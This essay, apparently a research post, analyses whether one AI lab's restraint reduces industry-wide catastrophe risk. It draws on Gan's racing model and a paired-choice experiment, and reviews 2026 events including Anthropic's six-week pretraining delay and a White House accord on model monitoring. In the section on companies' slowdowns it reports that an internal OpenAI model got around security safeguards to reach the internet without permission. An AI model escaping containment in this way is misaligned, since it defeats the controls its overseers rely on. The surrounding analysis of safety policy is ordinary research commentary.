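*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, *Nr* is 0.75 percent. It is three times the discount rate because a catastrophe would also destroy what the other two labs hope to gain, and a lab deciding alone ignores their losses. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 percent, so a racing lab refuses any delay that saves less than about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule, no lab can get ahead and the labs take one another's losses into account, so they accept a delay that saves as little as 0.25 percent a month.

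Neither threshold includes losses to anyone outside the labs. Even Gan's common rule is a bargain among developers for their own benefit, and a rule that also included the public's losses would presumably be at least as cautious.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed for that choice to make sense. The model therefore can't establish that the prize drives actual companies. It does show that impatience and indifference to other labs' losses would not be enough to explain a race this fast despite this much danger.

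How much the prize matters also depends on the order of the calculation. Gan finds that removing only the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts the full hazard of its own research, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap. These figures assume that racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At 25 percent, they fall to 69 and 20 percent.

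### What happens when one lab holds back

Gan also calculates what happens if one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing while the other two respond as they like. The other two labs slow down somewhat, and the total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Gan rightly concludes that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them, but 18 percentage points is still a large reduction.

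The table below adds two cases that Gan doesn't report, in which the other labs either carry on as before or go as fast as they can. Both follow from Gan's formula, which defines the industry's cumulative hazard as the average of the three labs' hazards.

| What happens | Other labs' computing power spent on capability research | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One nearly stops, the others respond as Gan predicts | 35% | 57% |
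| One nearly stops, the others carry on as before | 50% | 61% |
| One nearly stops, the others go as fast as they can | 95% | 68% |
| All race, with safety research doubled to 10% | 59% | 68% |
| All race, with safety research raised to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| All follow the common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Most of the 18-point benefit of holding back alone comes from removing the lab's own danger, and only about 4 points come from the other labs slowing down. Even if the other labs respond in the worst way, the total risk stays below where it started, because labs that already spend half their computing power on research can't speed up much. If Alder, Birch and Cedar were like Gan's labs, Alder couldn't raise the total risk by nearly stopping.

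But Gan's labs are identical, so none is more careful than the others. Suppose Alder's system is less dangerous than its rivals' at every speed. By the same formula, if Alder were about 45 percent as dangerous as each of the others, their worst response would exactly cancel the benefit of its stopping. Stopping could do harm only if Alder were safer than that and its rivals responded very badly.

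Rival labs could respond in harmful ways that Gan's model excludes. In the model, labs can't cut their safety research below 5 percent, and they can't hire the researchers or buy the chips of a competitor that leaves. Anthropic's fear that the least careful developers would set the pace is partly about these responses, so the model is no reason to dismiss it.

The model gives more support to Amodei's hope that rivals will copy good practice. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk from racing would fall to 54 percent, a slightly bigger improvement than if one lab nearly stopped. The labs would undo some of the gain by racing harder, since safer models make speed less frightening. To do as much good by staying as by stopping, Alder would have to get the whole industry to devote roughly four times as much computing power to safety, and show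 that the industry wouldn't have done so without it.

Amodei also claims that the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. In Gan's model, an additional lab makes the others race harder. The risk is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, even though Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't change how dangerous the industry is at a given speed. When Gan assumes instead that each lab brings its own danger, the total risk still rises with the number of labs. A careful newcomer would have to improve the other labs enough to offset the risk added by its entry.

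Gan also assumes that each lab chooses one speed at the start and keeps to it, so no lab can react to what a rival does. The model leaves out foreign competitors and the revenue that labs earn from customers along the way. Different assumptions can give different answers. In a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, which Gan cites, two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and it is harder for them to slow down when they can hide their capabilities. Models like these are useful for finding what an argument has to assume, but we can't learn from them whether Google would slow down if Anthropic did.

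### A laboratory race between pairs of people

Experiments can show how people behave when a model's equations don't set their choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which paired participants each chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player a step and a half and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. The setback applied only to players who won or tied.

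A player's chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after every further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

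The groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent chose Unsafe about equally often, although the researchers had registered a prediction before the experiment that people facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely. A separate measure of people's general attitude to risk didn't predict who chose Unsafe, though the researchers had expected it to.

The results in the paper's title come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran afterwards, on 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. There is weaker evidence that being ahead made players more careful. Among pairs who had both just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that left out players' first-round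 choices (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe didn't become more careful with a lead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a reckless opponent than that falling behind makes them reckless.

Players whose opponents had chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Safe themselves, which suggests that players can copy restraint as well as risk-taking. This weakens the case for dropping a safeguard because a rival did, since rivals may respond in kind. The result is less informative about stopping, because it compares careful and careless ways of continuing. A player who chooses Safe is still in the race and moves two thirds as fast.

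Several other differences make it hard to apply the result to companies. An Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI developer endangers the public, and the experiment can't show how players would behave if their carelessness could hurt a stranger. There were also only two players, so each knew whom they were responding to. With five developers, some of them secretive, restraint by one is easier to miss. Company decisions also pass through boards, investors and lawyers. The experiment makes it plausible that executives react to one another more than to the size of the danger, but an effect measured among anonymous participants can't be used to estimate how large it would be among companies.

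### Would restraint calm a rival or tempt it?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that refraining from a race makes opponents less likely to race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Their argument is mainly about powerful states. It makes sense if much of the racing is defensive, because a country that hurries for fear that a rival will dominate it has less reason to hurry when the rival slows down. The same could be true of companies. Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field partly supports this argument.

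The best reply is that some rivals race for gain, not out of fear. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, and Gan's model can be used to work out when they would. When one lab slows down a little, each remaining lab becomes more likely to win. Each then has less to gain from hurrying, because it already expects to do better. But the contest between the remaining labs also becomes closer, so a month's lead changes the odds by more.

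Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. Rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without winning it, where *N* is the number of labs. With three labs, the threshold is three times. Gan assumes the prize is worth exactly that much, so a small delay by one lab has no effect on the others. With five labs, the threshold is fifteen times. Rivals are therefore more likely to speed up in response to a modest delay in an industry of four or five companies than in one of three.

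The damage from a bad response also grows with the number of rivals. With three labs, Alder had to be less than about 45 percent as dangerous as the others before their worst response could outweigh the benefit of its stopping. With five labs that all start by spending half their computing power on research, that threshold rises to about 90 percent, so Alder would need to be only slightly safer than the rest. This is the strongest support for continuing in Gan's model, although it shows only that rivals could cancel the benefit, not that they would.

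Karnofsky's point can hold for some companies and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's for others. A pause by one developer might calm one rival and tempt another to speed up, and total risk depends on the combined effect. To justify continuing, the developer needs to say which rival would speed up and how much spare capacity that rival has to do so, because a claim about "competitors" in general is too vague.

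In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley defends continuing by supposing that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. These odds make stopping alone the riskier choice only if Anthropic's system would replace the others. If Anthropic and one rival both go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance that both turn out well is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, which is lower than the 60 percent chance if only the rival goes ahead.

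Dearnaley's reasoning works if the first company to succeed can then protect everybody from later systems. Amodei's hope of using well-made AI for defence is a little like this, but he denies that the race to the top is a race to finish first, so his argument can't depend much on winning. If the danger continues after the first success, the total risk depends on the number of companies at the frontier as well as the quality of the best one.

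A pause that calms an American rival may have no effect on a Chinese one. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project supplied the scenario behind Gan's figures, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than that lead, so he sees an early pause as a step towards an international deal. A company that accepts the same figures could instead conclude that its own delay is pointless. No leading company has yet paused for long enough to see how China would react, so there isn't enough evidence to settle this.

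### What companies did after Anthropic changed its policy

If Anthropic's example had been keeping its rivals' safety standards higher, those standards should have fallen after it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. At OpenAI, at least, they didn't visibly fall. The release rule in the second framework OpenAI introduced in May makes no exception for what rivals do. But OpenAI wrote that framework to satisfy legal requirements, so the rule may be a result of legislation.

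The history before February doesn't clearly support a race to the top either. Safety frameworks spread after Anthropic's first one, as Amodei's theory predicts. But weaker terms may have spread too, since OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals came six months after Anthropic's exception of October 2024. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic in either case, but if Anthropic's example explains the frameworks, it may also explain OpenAI's clause.

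Amodei's evidence is that other companies took an interest in Anthropic's practices after recruits praised them. Mowshowitz likes this effect but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so other employers may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. Even if the mechanism works, it probably favours practices that recruits find attractive, and slower research may not be one of them, since ambitious researchers tend to want to work on the newest models.

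OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026, but each mainly in response to its own accidents. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. According to Axios, Anthropic moved staff to security work and required them to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. Both companies were also releasing some models to selected partners first, but neither stopped development altogether. Because the two had similar accidents within weeks of each other, we can't tell how much either company's slowdown influenced the other's.

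Their public statements became even more alike. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, backed him within hours. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, appoint an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

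The accord is some of the better evidence for the race to the top. Earlier that month Anthropic had unilaterally promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei writes that the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The government was also involved, so it's hard to say how much was due to Anthropic. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model it would leave each lab as keen to race as before. So far companies have adopted one another's checks more readily than they have matched one another's delays.

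### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start training its next model until at least January because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company would use the delay to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He reserved the right to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

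Press accounts differed slightly on what had stopped. Eadicicco reported a pause on the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) listed paused launches among the safety steps Anthropic had already taken. The six-week figure applies to pretraining, the long first stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models. Other research on making models more capable also continues, which is why Lifland expects the delay to achieve so little.

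*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. It was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers may matter more than the six weeks. A company that takes a hundred people off capability research slows itself down for as long as they stay away. It also gets more safety research, which is what makes delay useful in Gan's model.

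The delay doesn't depend on what rivals do. Amodei didn't say that Anthropic would resume early if OpenAI went ahead, or that it was responding to a competitor's restraint. The delay also goes beyond what the scenarios in Anthropic's policy clearly required, since the company had no clear lead and not every competitor had strong safeguards. Amodei mentions competitors only to show how much Anthropic gives up by waiting. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

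The announcement is therefore evidence against the simple claim that a company can't hold back while its rivals go ahead, but much weaker evidence that a company could hold back for long. Amodei suggests that the law he proposes require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days by itself. Lifland expects that the longer wait, if a law applied it to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay it by about four weeks. So Anthropic was willing to accept alone about a fifth of the restraint that it would accept if everyone had to.

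Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have moved its computing power to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower. Nolan mentions rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed and some experts thought overblown. Amodei had ruled out an incident as the reason for the delay. Outsiders can't check any of this without seeing the original training schedule.

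According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and a six-week delay is short relative to a company's future. But the rise is still evidence against some executives' claim that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposed adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Lotz describes the essay as echoing Amodei's concerns. The proposals are for the whole industry, and Lotz mentions no new delay to OpenAI's own training. Given the timing, Altman and Brockman had probably already been working on the essay, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's delay changed OpenAI's mind.

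Better evidence could come in the next few months, because the rivals all learned of the delay on a known date. If one of them now postpones a training run it had planned for December, that would support Amodei's theory, and if one brings a run forward, that would support Karnofsky's worry about opportunists. But companies keep their schedules private and may change them for other reasons, such as a new Congress or an accident of their own. The outside evaluators who now work inside some of these companies are best placed to find out, because they could ask when each training run was due to start and whether that date changed after 30 November.
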